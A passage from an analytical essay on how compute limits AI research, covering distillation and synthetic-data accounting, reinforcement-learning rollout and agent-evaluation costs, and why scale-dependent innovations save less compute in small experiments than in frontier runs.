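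| Number of students | Ordinary training (10²¹ FLOP) | Distillation, new predictions for each student | Distillation, stored predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 6 | 9.9 | 7.4 |
| 100 | 60 | 46 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 406 | 126 |

For a single student, distillation takes about ten times as much compute as ordinary training. It starts to save compute at the 13th student if the teacher's predictions are stored, or at the 30th if they are not. If the laboratory already has the teacher because it sells access to it, distillation saves compute from the first student, but the saving is only 1.5-fold when the teacher has to process new text each time.

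A laboratory comparing model designs can train them all on the same text, so it can store the teacher's predictions and reuse them. It needs new predictions when it compares training texts or uses on-policy distillation, in which each student model generates its own text.

Busbridge and colleagues tested the trade-off on models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion tokens. When they counted the compute used to train the teacher, the student always had a higher loss than an ordinary model trained with the same total compute. If the teacher already existed or had other uses, distillation did better until ordinary training caught up, which took more training for larger students.

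They also found that a better teacher can produce a worse student. As the teacher improves, its predictions become harder for a small model to imitate, and eventually the student's loss rises. A laboratory that keeps its test models at a fixed small size therefore cannot count on each new teacher to save more compute than the last.

The same accounting shrinks the saving reported by Thinking Machines. Its student model had already trained on 400,000 teacher-written answers and scored 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation raised the score to 70% using 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, including the teacher's grading. Thinking Machines estimates that reaching 70% by training on more teacher-written answers would take 9 times as much compute if the answers already existed, and 30 times as much if the teacher had to write them. But both methods start from the same 400,000 answers, and including the compute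 for that first stage reduces the saving to about fourfold, still without counting the teacher's own training.

### Synthetic and filtered text

A stronger model can also improve the training text. It can rewrite untidy web pages as clear explanations, or write exercises with worked solutions. Developers call such text synthetic data. To help filter web pages, a strong model can grade a sample for usefulness, and a much smaller model can learn to predict the grades and sort the remaining billions of pages.

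*Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* lists several large gains. Quality filtering made the FineWeb-Edu collection about 8 times as efficient per token, and training on BeyondWeb, a collection of rephrased web documents, was 7.7 times as fast. Olmo 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, matched Alibaba's Qwen3 32B with about a sixth of the training tokens. Epoch AI treats the Olmo 3 figure as an upper limit on the gain from distillation, since the model's training included other improvements. The size of these gains also depends on the baseline, because a filter shows a larger gain when compared with badly filtered text.

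Rewritten text is easier to reuse than a teacher's grading. Rewriting 20 billion tokens with a 3-billion-parameter model takes at least 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, as much as training the small student above. A laboratory that used the text for one experiment would double the compute that experiment required. If it ran a hundred experiments on the same text, rewriting would add 1% to the compute for each.

### How much software progress comes from data

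The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is better data. He points out that Qwen3 is far more capable than Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, even though their designs and training methods are almost the same. Llama 2 learned mostly from lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3's developers gave it large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Millidge also notes that the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from AI laboratories as far as he could tell.

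Millidge admits that he has little detailed evidence and that some advances are hard to classify. For example, reinforcement learning on checkable problems is a new method, but it began to work partly because better data had produced models that sometimes solved such problems. As a direct test, he proposes training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute.

*pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports a similar experiment that combined model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run. At that size, newer data reduced the compute needed for a given score on ten fairly easy benchmarks by a factor of 12.0, and newer model recipes by a factor of 3.7.

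If the two gains were independent, they would multiply to about 44-fold. The measured gain from changing both was 1.57 times a year, or only about 15-fold over six years. The article describes the gains as mostly independent, because adding separate effects for model and data explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. But the compute savings clearly overlap, so any split between data and model is somewhat arbitrary.

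The experiment may also exaggerate the importance of data for frontier runs. A small model can learn from only a limited amount of text, so careful selection helps it. A large model may do better with more text of lower average quality, because strict filtering leaves so little that the model has to train on it many times. If so, data filtering saves more compute in small experiments than in frontier runs, and the filter that works best in a small test could be the wrong choice for a large model. The experiment also left out synthetic data and reinforcement learning, which have produced much of the recent progress.

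In Epoch AI's essay, Ho agrees that data probably accounts for most of the gains but doubts that it accounts for all of them. Some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data, and still found very fast progress. When Ho and his co-authors broke down their own estimate, most of the gain seemed to come from using data more efficiently, but small changes to the fitting procedure could reverse the result. He therefore also gives a large role to designs that save more compute in larger training runs. He thinks data is the better explanation for the most recent gains, since capabilities kept improving over a year in which training compute grew little.

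The answer matters for the feedback loop because work on data may be easy to automate. Greenblatt, cited in the article on Patel's website, observes that many past data improvements are the kind automated researchers could find by testing one variation after another. Each test would still need compute, and stored teacher predictions would not help with tests that change the text.

### Cheap experiments below the teacher's level

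Borrowing compute from a teacher model reduces the new compute needed for experiments on less capable models, but it does not by itself let a laboratory train a model beyond the teacher. Suppose a laboratory has never used more than 10²⁵ FLOP for a single model. Distillation can give it a similar model with less compute, as Ho notes, but being able to imitate its existing model does not make a new run of 10²⁵ FLOP produce a more capable one.

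In the feedback-loop model, distillation increases the number of experiments at a fixed capability, which raises the pass-through θ if those experiments remain useful. Much of this gain depends on someone continuing to train better teacher models. If the stock of chips is fixed, the laboratory has to train these teachers on the same chips that run its experiments.

The supply of AI researchers may also depend on new teacher models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of the fall in inference costs to distilling ever-better frontier models into smaller "mini" versions. If that is right, the cost of running an AI researcher of a given ability would fall more slowly once frontier models stopped improving.

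The savings also have a limit at any one time. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can preserve a broad range of capabilities with several times less compute, and that much larger savings are possible for narrow skills. Ho would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same range of abilities.

### Learning without a stronger teacher

In self-distillation, a model learns from its own output, so there is no stronger teacher to borrow from. Epoch AI has used one such method to test automated researchers. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had models write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems. They sampled more varied tokens than usual but excluded the least likely ones, then trained each model on its own solutions without checking whether they were correct. One version of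 Qwen3 improved from 42.4% to 55.3% on LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming.

Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that code has some positions where only one token makes sense and others where several approaches could work. Any single setting for randomness is too loose for the first kind or too strict for the second. Training on the filtered samples removes unlikely errors where precision matters and keeps variety where it helps. Changing the original model's settings gave at most 43.5%, so the training did change the model. But they interpret the gain as capability the model already had and could not fully use, so gains of this kind must run out.

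*$\pi^2$* (2026) provides similar evidence. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B trained on its own reasoning and improved from 37.95 to 42.35 when it had to answer with little reasoning. It did not improve with extensive reasoning, although its scores there were higher to begin with. The model seems to have learned to use fewer steps on tasks it could already do with extensive reasoning.

Other methods give a copy of the model extra information, such as a correct solution or an error message, and train the original to match the copy's predictions. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, retested one such method, SDPO. Its developers had trained and tested it on the same programming problems, changing only the checks that the programs had to pass. On new problems, SDPO lowered the scores of three models by 0.5 to 9.9 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning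 raised them by 2.6 to 4.9 points.

More precise feedback may work better. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, gave the copy a separate critic's feedback on each reasoning step and beat the same standard form of reinforcement learning by 16 points. Because the critic is another source of help, its compute belongs in the total.

Problems with checkable answers are a more important exception. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a model can generate many solutions, keep those that pass a check and train on them. The check adds information the model did not have about which of its attempts are right. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts can learn from that success, and after training it may solve similar ones regularly. Harder problems that it almost never solved before then become feasible. This can raise the frontier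 without a stronger teacher, at least in mathematics and programming, where checking is easy and reliable.

The laboratory uses its own compute to get this improvement. If the model has 30 billion active parameters and writes 10,000 tokens per attempt, a hundred attempts take 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. At a hundred attempts per correct solution, collecting 100,000 correct solutions would take 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, fifty times the compute of the small training run.

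A weaker model can sometimes do part of this work for a stronger one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter student that initially scored 56.7% on AIME 2024 and a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher that scored 51.3% after reinforcement learning. Directly imitating the teacher lowered the student's score to about 50%. Feng and colleagues instead compared the teacher's predictions before and after its reinforcement learning and trained the student to favour the tokens that had become more likely, which raised the student's score to 63.1%.

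In a separate comparison, Feng and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on the small model for 160 hours on 32 chips, then transferred the change to the larger model in 4 hours on 8 chips. Together, the two steps took about half the chip time of reinforcement learning on the larger model and gave better results for the same number of training steps. If the method worked at frontier size, small experiments could directly improve large models. The evidence so far covers only students with up to 7 billion parameters, and they report that the method can fail when the teacher's changes mean little in the situations the student encounters.

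### What a distilled model can show about a new method

Distillation lets researchers study some methods on models that would otherwise be too weak. For example, reinforcement learning on checkable problems teaches a model nothing if every attempt fails. The table below gives Epoch AI's figures for DeepSeek-R1 and three of its students. Even the smallest student solves more than a quarter of the AIME problems, so Feng and colleagues could use it for their experiments.

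| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smaller students lose some abilities more than others. The smallest keeps most of the teacher's score on MATH, a set of competition-style problems, but scores not far above the 25% expected from guessing on GPQA's science questions. A method that helps with such questions could look useless when tested on this model. Distilled models also tend to be weaker at recalling facts than their benchmark scores suggest.

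Distillation can also hide differences between model designs. A design that learns poorly from raw text may still learn well from a stronger teacher model, but the next frontier run may have no such teacher. Before adopting a new design, a laboratory would need to compare it with the old one by training both without a teacher.

Researchers can also misidentify the cause of an improvement. In one self-distillation method for mathematics, a model that answered without reasoning was trained to imitate a copy of itself that could reason at length and see a reference solution. Adhinarta and colleagues found that removing the solution barely changed the copy's predictions. The model had mainly learned to imitate longer reasoning, but without this control, researchers would have credited the solution for the improvement.

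The length of a test can change its result too. On problems used in training, SDPO was ahead of ordinary reinforcement learning after 80 steps. With both Qwen3 models, reinforcement learning overtook SDPO after about 160 steps, so a lab that stopped early to save compute would have picked the wrong method.

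## Rollouts and evaluations as a growing share of experiment cost

Reinforcement-learning experiments like these use a lot of compute because the model has to generate its own training data. Tests of AI agents, which use tools such as a code editor or a web browser to carry out long tasks, also consist almost entirely of running a model. As research relies more on both, the number of experiments a laboratory can do depends more on how efficiently it can run models and less on how efficiently it can train them.

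### One step of reinforcement learning

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Each step had three parts:

1. Generate. The model writes 16 attempts at each of 48 problems, or 768 attempts in all. Each attempt can be up to about 14,000 tokens long.
2. Grade. A program checks the final answers, gives each correct attempt 1 and each wrong one −1, and subtracts the average for that problem. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the average is −0.5, so a correct attempt counts as +1.5 and a wrong one as −0.5.
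3. Update. The training program makes the tokens in attempts with positive scores more likely and the others less likely. It then sends the new parameters to the chips that generate text.

The next training step needs new rollouts because the old ones came from an earlier version of the model. But in ordinary training, a laboratory can reuse the same stored text in every experiment.

Generation takes two operations per parameter for each token and the update takes six, so generation accounts for only a quarter of the arithmetic. It still takes most of the time, because the model writes one token at a time and the chips have to load the parameters from memory again for each one. During the update, the chips can process all the tokens of an attempt at once. If generation takes 70% of the time, the chips calculate during generation at about a seventh of their speed during the update.

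In most measurements, generation takes between half and four fifths of training time. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, timed training on data from a production system. Generation took 49% of each step, or 58% in a version with longer reasoning. They also cite earlier measurements of 70%, 85% and, for very long outputs, over 90%. *SRT* (2026) reports an average of 65% across four training algorithms, and *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports 58–71% for a 7-billion-parameter model. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that the share can reach 70% when attempts can be up to 16,000 tokens long.

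Some developers run generation and training on separate chips. Khatri and Madaan's team used 64 of its 80 chips for generation. For the larger reasoning model in *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 used 20 servers to generate attempts and 8 to train, and the training chips still spent 75% of their time waiting for data. A training method that needed half the arithmetic would have let Ai2 use fewer training chips but would not have finished the run sooner. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), generation also accounted for most of the energy used in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning.

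Much of the generation time goes to waiting for a few long attempts. In one run in *EfficientRollout*, half the attempts finished within 13 seconds and 99% within 30, but the last took about 88. Waiting for the final 1% therefore took two thirds of the generation time, while most of the chips' capacity sat idle. Choosing problems of similar difficulty does not fully solve this, because attempts at the same problem also vary in length. *DARTS* (2026) found that the longest can be more than ten times the average.

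### How large a reinforcement-learning experiment has to be

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 chip-hours to find out which training methods keep improving with more compute. They first tested individual choices in runs of 3,500 to 4,000 chip-hours. They then combined the best ones into a recipe and reversed one choice at a time, in runs of 16,000 chip-hours each. The largest run took 100,000 chip-hours. By comparison, the $270 training run described earlier took 135 chip-hours, on slower chips.

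To compare methods, they fitted this curve to each run:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

R is the share of attempts at held-out problems that succeed after C chip-hours, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling that the method approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose two methods start at 30% and have B = 1 (the numbers are invented). The first has a ceiling of 50% and gets halfway from 30% to its ceiling in 2,000 chip-hours. The second has a ceiling of 60% but needs 8,000 chip-hours to get halfway. The first method leads by 43% to 40% after 4,000 chip-hours, but the second leads by 50% to 48% after 16,000 and by 58% to 50% after 100,000. In real runs, small batches of problems and a shorter maximum length for attempts both looked better early on but fell behind later.

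The curve modestly reduces the compute needed for a comparison. A curve fitted to the first 8,000 chip-hours of a run predicted its results at 16,000, and one fitted to the first 50,000 predicted the results at 100,000. That saves half the compute, whereas scaling laws for ordinary training let researchers use tests thousands of times smaller than the final run. The fits also exclude roughly the first 1,500 chip-hours, when scores rise rapidly and almost linearly instead of following the curve, so a very short test cannot produce a useful fit.

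Measuring progress also takes compute. Every 100 steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of 1,000 held-out problems. That is 16,000 attempts, compared with 76,800 for training over the same steps. Three repeats of the same recipe also gave slightly different ceilings, so the team treats differences of less than two percentage points as noise. Detecting a smaller improvement would require repeating whole training runs.

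Experiments of this kind have become more important as developers put more compute into reinforcement learning. According to the same paper, DeepSeek used 100,000 chip-hours to train R1-Zero with reinforcement learning, only 3.75% of the compute for its initial training. OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 (2024) and o3 (2025).

### What agent evaluations cost

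*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks covering programming, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000 and used 2.5 billion tokens, an average of $1.84 and 115,000 tokens per attempt. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) calculated that testing one agent on eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks costs a median of about $800.

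The cost of running a benchmark once varies widely. The next table gives figures from Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026).

| Benchmark | One evaluation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 software bugs | $4–$1,600 |
| GAIA | A set of general assistant tasks | $8–$2,829 |
| MLE-Bench | 75 machine-learning competitions | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Reproducing 20 research papers | About $9,500 |

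These figures include the prices that model providers charge customers, so a developer testing its own model would pay less. Some of the spending also seems avoidable. On a web-browsing benchmark, one agent cost $1,577 and scored 40%, while another cost $171 and scored 42%.

Grading can be a large part of the cost when no simple program can check the answer. In PaperBench, an attempt at one paper costs about $400, and grading it with a small model costs $66. Using a stronger model as the judge would raise the grading cost to about $830, twice the cost of the attempt.

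Benchmarks that test research ability have a further cost because the agent has to train its own models. In one pass through MLE-Bench, this training uses 1,800 chip-hours and accounts for about half of the $5,500 cost. Halving the price of running the agent would therefore let a laboratory run only about a third more of these tests on the same budget.

### Telling a real gain from noise

An agent can fail a task that it solved in an earlier run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 combinations of model, software and settings ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The scores of identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores still varied when they turned off the deliberate randomness in the model's choice of tokens, because small rounding differences can change a token.

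In one case, two runs matched for the first 93 tokens. One run then proposed searching for a particular piece of code, and the other proposed checking the source code more generally. The first inserted its change in the wrong place and failed, while the second solved the task.

The number of runs needed to detect an improvement depends on its size, δ, and on the standard deviation of the scores, σ. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the figures that Bjarnason and colleagues give follow the standard formula

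runs per agent ≈ 15.7 × (σ ÷ δ)²

so halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. The table uses their median σ of 1.5 points and assumes a price of $400 per pass. The last two columns cover both agents in the comparison.

| Real difference | Runs per agent | Total attempts | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 1 | 1,000 | $800 |
| 5 points | 2 | 2,000 | $1,600 |
| 2 points | 9 | 9,000 | $7,200 |
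| 1 point | 36 | 36,000 | $28,800 |

Detecting a one-point difference takes more attempts than the entire Holistic Agent Leaderboard used in 2025. At 115,000 tokens per attempt, running those attempts on a model with 100 billion active parameters would take about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly seven times the compute of the small training run. A laboratory testing several new agents can reuse the runs of its existing agent, which at best halves the compute.

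Using fewer tasks saves compute only if the remaining tasks are more informative. Otherwise, with a tenth of the tasks, chance affects the score about three times as much, so the comparison needs ten times as many repeats and the total number of attempts stays the same. On older benchmarks of short questions, researchers have cut the compute 100- to 200-fold while keeping nearly the same ranking of models. For agents, the best method that Hugging Face describes keeps only the tasks that earlier agents solved 30–70% of the time, and the saving is just 2- to 3.5-fold.

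### The arithmetic of partial speedups

If rollouts make up a share s of an experiment's cost and become k times as cheap, the same chips can run

1 ÷ (1 − s + s ÷ k)

times as many experiments. Engineers know this as Amdahl's law. For s = 0.7 and k = 2, the result is 1 ÷ (0.3 + 0.35), or 1.54. If the training part becomes twice as cheap instead, the result is 1 ÷ (0.7 + 0.15), or 1.18.

| Rollouts' share of the cost | Training half as expensive | Rollouts half as expensive | Rollouts a tenth as expensive | Rollouts free |
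|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.33× | 1.33× | 1.8× | 2× |
| 70% | 1.18× | 1.54× | 2.7× | 3.3× |
| 90% | 1.05× | 1.82× | 5.3× | 10× |

In *TAILROLL* (2026), a system for speeding up the slowest attempts cut generation from 1,946 to 1,287 seconds per step, a 1.51x speedup. Generation had taken 62% of the step's time, so the formula predicts a 1.27x speedup for the whole step. The measured time fell from 3,135 to 2,447 seconds, a 1.28x speedup.

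Uneven progress also changes how an experiment's compute is divided between training and rollouts. Suppose that in one year training becomes 10 times as efficient and inference 3.2 times, as in the earlier example. An experiment that started with 70% of its compute in rollouts would then need about a quarter as much compute in total, and rollouts would make up 88% of it. Doubling training efficiency again would allow only 6% more experiments. In the feedback-loop model, the pass-through from better training methods falls from about 0.3 to 0.1, even if researchers keep running the same experiment.

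### Ways to make rollouts cheaper

Reducing the number of active parameters cuts the arithmetic needed for generation, training and evaluation, so the savings aren't limited to one stage. But a smaller model may learn more slowly. Khatri and colleagues found that a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters overtook their 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute, even though it used more compute per token.

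In speculative decoding, a method that needs little compute guesses the next several tokens and the model checks them all in one pass, so the chip loads the parameters once for several tokens. In *SRT*, the guesses come from the model's earlier attempts at the same problem, which are often very similar. In *EfficientRollout*, the model makes the guesses itself. Speculative decoding is most useful near the end of a step, when only a few long attempts remain and the chip has unused arithmetic capacity.

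Caching matters most for agents, which take many turns and need all the earlier ones as context. Suppose each turn adds 1,000 tokens. An agent that rereads the full history every turn processes about 5 million tokens over 100 turns and 31 million over 250. If the chips keep the results of earlier calculations in memory, the agent processes only 100,000 tokens over 100 turns and 250,000 over 250, although each new token must still be compared with all the earlier ones.

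Asynchronous training reduces waiting by letting the model start new attempts before the current update is complete. Khatri and Madaan's team found that a version of this approach reached about the same performance ceiling with less compute. Some attempts then come from an outdated version of the model, which can make learning less reliable, so the team limited the lag to eight updates.

Laboratories can also avoid attempts that teach the model nothing. If all 16 attempts at a problem get the same score, subtracting the average leaves zero for each, so they provide no training signal. For a problem that the model solves once in a hundred attempts, this happens 85% of the time. Dropping problems that the model already solves at least 90% of the time raised the performance ceiling in the experiments by Khatri's team. Very hard problems are more difficult to drop because researchers often want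 the model to learn them.

For evaluations, *EarlyEval* (2026) predicts from the first part of an attempt whether the agent will succeed, so the attempt can end early. On agents left out of the predictor's training data, it substantially reduced token use and largely preserved the agents' ranking. It could still misjudge a new agent that is unusually good at recovering from early mistakes.

The reported speedups are hard to combine into a total. A method that makes each training step faster may also make each step less useful, so training needs more steps. Of the 80 methods that Gholipour and colleagues compared, only 12 had reported gains in both speed and learning. Asynchronous training and better scheduling work mainly by removing idle time, so they offer little further gain once most of it is gone.

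### Longer tasks against cheaper attempts

Attempts have become longer as models have improved. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, notes that GPT-2 could do only software tasks that take a person a few seconds, while recent agents succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person a few hours. At the same hourly cost, an attempt at a task twice as long would cost twice as much. Test designers have adapted by allowing longer attempts. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, raised the turn limit in one of its tests from 100 to 250.

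Longer attempts can also produce better models. When Khatri and colleagues raised the token limit from 14,000 to 32,000, the model learned more slowly at first but reached a higher ceiling. The update also takes more compute when attempts are longer, because the model trains on more tokens.

Some newer models need fewer tokens for the same work. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a blog post about an Epoch AI analysis, compares two OpenAI models that both scored about 27% on a mathematics test. The April 2025 model used 43 million tokens, and the December model used 5 million. The Decoder reports Anthropic's claim that its Opus 5 model needs 26% fewer steps for similar performance. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used a third as many tokens as its predecessor on coding tasks. Astra still cost about 15% more per task because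 its price per token was 2.5 times as high. If the higher price reflects a larger model, the saving in compute was smaller than the saving in tokens.

Costs clearly fall faster at a fixed level of performance. Software improvements alone cut the cost of reaching a given benchmark score about threefold a year, so researchers who keep using the same tasks can run many more attempts each year on the same chips.

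In tests at the frontier, token use and model size have grown faster than the price per token has fallen. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the highest-scoring model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year on three benchmarks. The evidence is thin, because each benchmark had only five to seven record-setting models, but the average cost across all models also stayed level or rose. The researchers expect the cost of reinforcement learning to rise similarly, since it also needs many attempts at increasingly complex tasks.

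The 2026 figures suggest a closer balance. In June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest score in Artificial Analysis's main index, at $3.25 per task. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first, at $7.63 and $3.26 per task. The lowest cost of getting the top score therefore stayed about the same, even though the index had moved to a newer version of at least one test. Three months is too short to establish a trend, and prices depend partly on each company's profit margin.

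Frontier costs would probably rise more slowly on a fixed stock of chips. Developers set the recent records partly by training larger models on more hardware, and without that growth new records would take longer. But a laboratory with fixed hardware would also lose the benefit of better chips, which lowered the measured costs by a factor of about 1.4 a year.

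## Why small experiments gain less than frontier runs

A new method can save much more compute in a large training run than in a small one. Most estimates of software progress are for released models, so the compute needed for the small runs that laboratories use to test ideas may not have fallen as fast.

Epoch AI points out that a tenfold efficiency gain each year would compound to about a million-fold over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, although the two models' designs are not very different. Better data probably explains part of this discrepancy, and another part may come from a few inventions that became more valuable as training runs grew.

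### Parallel lines and steeper lines

When the loss above its floor is plotted against training compute on logarithmic axes, a scaling law is a straight line that slopes downwards. A method that halves the compute needed to reach any given loss shifts the whole line left, parallel to the original, so experiments of any size show the same twofold gain.

On a graph with training compute on the horizontal axis, a new method may have a steeper line than the old one. The two lines are close together on the left, where runs are small, and spread apart towards the right. Such a method is called a scale-dependent innovation because its efficiency gain changes with the amount of training compute.

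For example, suppose the loss above the floor falls as compute^−0.15 with an old method and as compute^−0.18 with a new one, and both do equally well at 10¹⁶ FLOP (the numbers are invented). To match a run of C FLOP with the new method, the old one needs more compute by a factor of

gain = (C ÷ 10¹⁶)^(0.18/0.15 − 1) = (C ÷ 10¹⁶)^0.2

The efficiency gain is 2.5-fold at 10¹⁸ FLOP, 6.3-fold at 10²⁰ and 40-fold at 10²⁴. A laboratory that scales its runs from 10²⁰ to 10²⁴ FLOP therefore seems to have made another sixfold gain in software, even if nobody has invented a better algorithm.

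### Which improvements grow with scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, is the most direct test of this idea for language models. The team first ran ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapping one modern component at a time for an older one and measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

| Modern component | What it replaced | Efficiency gain |
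|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU, a function applied inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17× |
| Rotary encoding of each token's position | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| Rescaling values before each step of a layer | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87× |
| The AdamW optimizer | Plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67× |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Older schedules | Under 1.05× |

Multiplying these gains together, as is usually done, overstates their combined effect. When the team reversed four changes at once without changing the optimizer, multiplying the separate results gave an expected 3.55-fold loss of efficiency. The fitted scaling curves showed only a 1.33-fold loss, and individual training curves showed a 2.7-fold loss. The team attributes the gap to modern components working well together, so that an old part reduces efficiency more in a modern model than in the model it came from.

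The next experiments compared three whole designs, using models of about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters: long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), modern transformers, and "retro" transformers with the four older components. The LSTM, the oldest design, reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary, while a transformer can process all the tokens of a training passage at once.

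The modern and retro transformers had almost the same slope, so the four newer components together reduced compute by a similar factor at every size. The LSTM's slope was clearly shallower, so the transformer's advantage over it grew with compute. In the paper's first version, that advantage was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. In a later revision, the figures are 7.9-fold and 29-fold.

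Between the two points in the first version, compute rises 30-fold and the gain rises 4.1-fold. If the gain is a power of compute, the exponent is

ln(26 ÷ 6.3) ÷ ln(30) ≈ 0.42

With an exponent of 0.42, a run 100 times smaller than another gets about a seventh of its gain, because 100^0.42 is roughly 7. The revised paper's fitted slopes, 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, imply an exponent of about 0.39 (0.093/0.067 − 1), so the smaller run would get about a sixth of the gain.

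Extending the first version's power law to 10²³ FLOP gives a gain of about 14,000-fold from the transformer alone. The paper's own extrapolation, which includes other innovations, exceeds 20,000-fold. But 10²³ FLOP is 100,000 times the compute of the largest run in the experiments. Even the 26-fold figure involves some extrapolation, because an LSTM would need about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to match that transformer, and the LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP, according to Epoch AI.

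### An error that small tests could not reveal

The other large scale-dependent gain came from dividing a run's compute differently between model size and training text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended spending most extra compute on larger models, with parameters growing as compute^0.73 and tokens as compute^0.27. DeepMind's "Chinchilla" study in 2022 found that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. Later work traced the error in the 2020 recommendation partly to the small size of the models OpenAI had tested.

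*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* derives a formula for the gain from correcting this mistake. It gives almost no gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 1.8-fold at 10²¹ and about 7-fold at 10²³. A laboratory comparing the two recommendations at 10¹⁹ FLOP would have found almost no difference, but following the mistaken one in a 10²³ FLOP run would have wasted most of the compute.

*On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of the paper's first version by the research group MIT FutureTech, attributes 91% of the total efficiency gain projected for 2025 to two changes, the move to transformers and the Chinchilla correction. The revised paper gives a total gain of 3,360-fold for a 2023 training run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. That size follows the compute growth trend among notable models, but the largest runs that year used far more. The total is the product of a 352-fold gain from moving to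 transformers, 3.7-fold from the Chinchilla correction and 2.6-fold from everything else. Counted in doublings, the first two make up 88% of the total.

If this is right, the growth of training runs caused much of what researchers have measured as software progress. The paper illustrates this with a series of modern mixture-of-experts models, each trained with more compute than the one before. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but their advantage over dense transformers stays at twofold, so the series shows no progress against that baseline. With a fixed stock of chips, training runs would eventually stop growing, and the part of measured progress that depends on their growth would stop too.

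### Doubts about the extrapolation

Small changes in the slopes have large effects over such a long range. Changing the difference between the LSTM and transformer slopes by 25% in either direction, while keeping the LSTM's measured performance at 10¹⁶ FLOP, changes the 2023 total from 3,360-fold to as little as 485-fold or as much as 35,860-fold. The measured slopes could also be wrong, because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and few have tried to do the same for LSTMs. Gundlach's team acknowledges that better settings might narrow the gap or change the slope. The experiments took three days on eight older chips, so a larger test seems feasible.

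The MIT study also covers only a few innovations and nothing after 2023. It assumes a constant twofold gain for mixture-of-experts designs, based on earlier work. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from August 2026, cites one paper that found a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP, with both gains growing with compute. The estimates differ, but either would make scale dependence more important than the MIT study suggests.

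Better data could have the opposite effect on the comparison. The MIT team did not test different training texts, and its total excludes the gain from better data, which is estimated in the literature at up to threefold. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* found a 12-fold gain from newer text at 10¹⁹ FLOP. The compute needed for small experiments may therefore have fallen by more than the 20-fold that the MIT paper suggests for runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP.

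The study also leaves out post-training. Forethought expects reinforcement learning on checkable problems to work better at larger scale too, but nobody has measured how the efficiency gain changes with compute. Success on familiar tasks also would not show whether the training generalises to new ones.

Better designs also do more than improve efficiency. *pretraining progress is mostly data* argues that many of them mattered because they made large runs possible, by preventing training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. A small experiment that never had these problems gains nothing from solving them.

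### Tests at two model sizes

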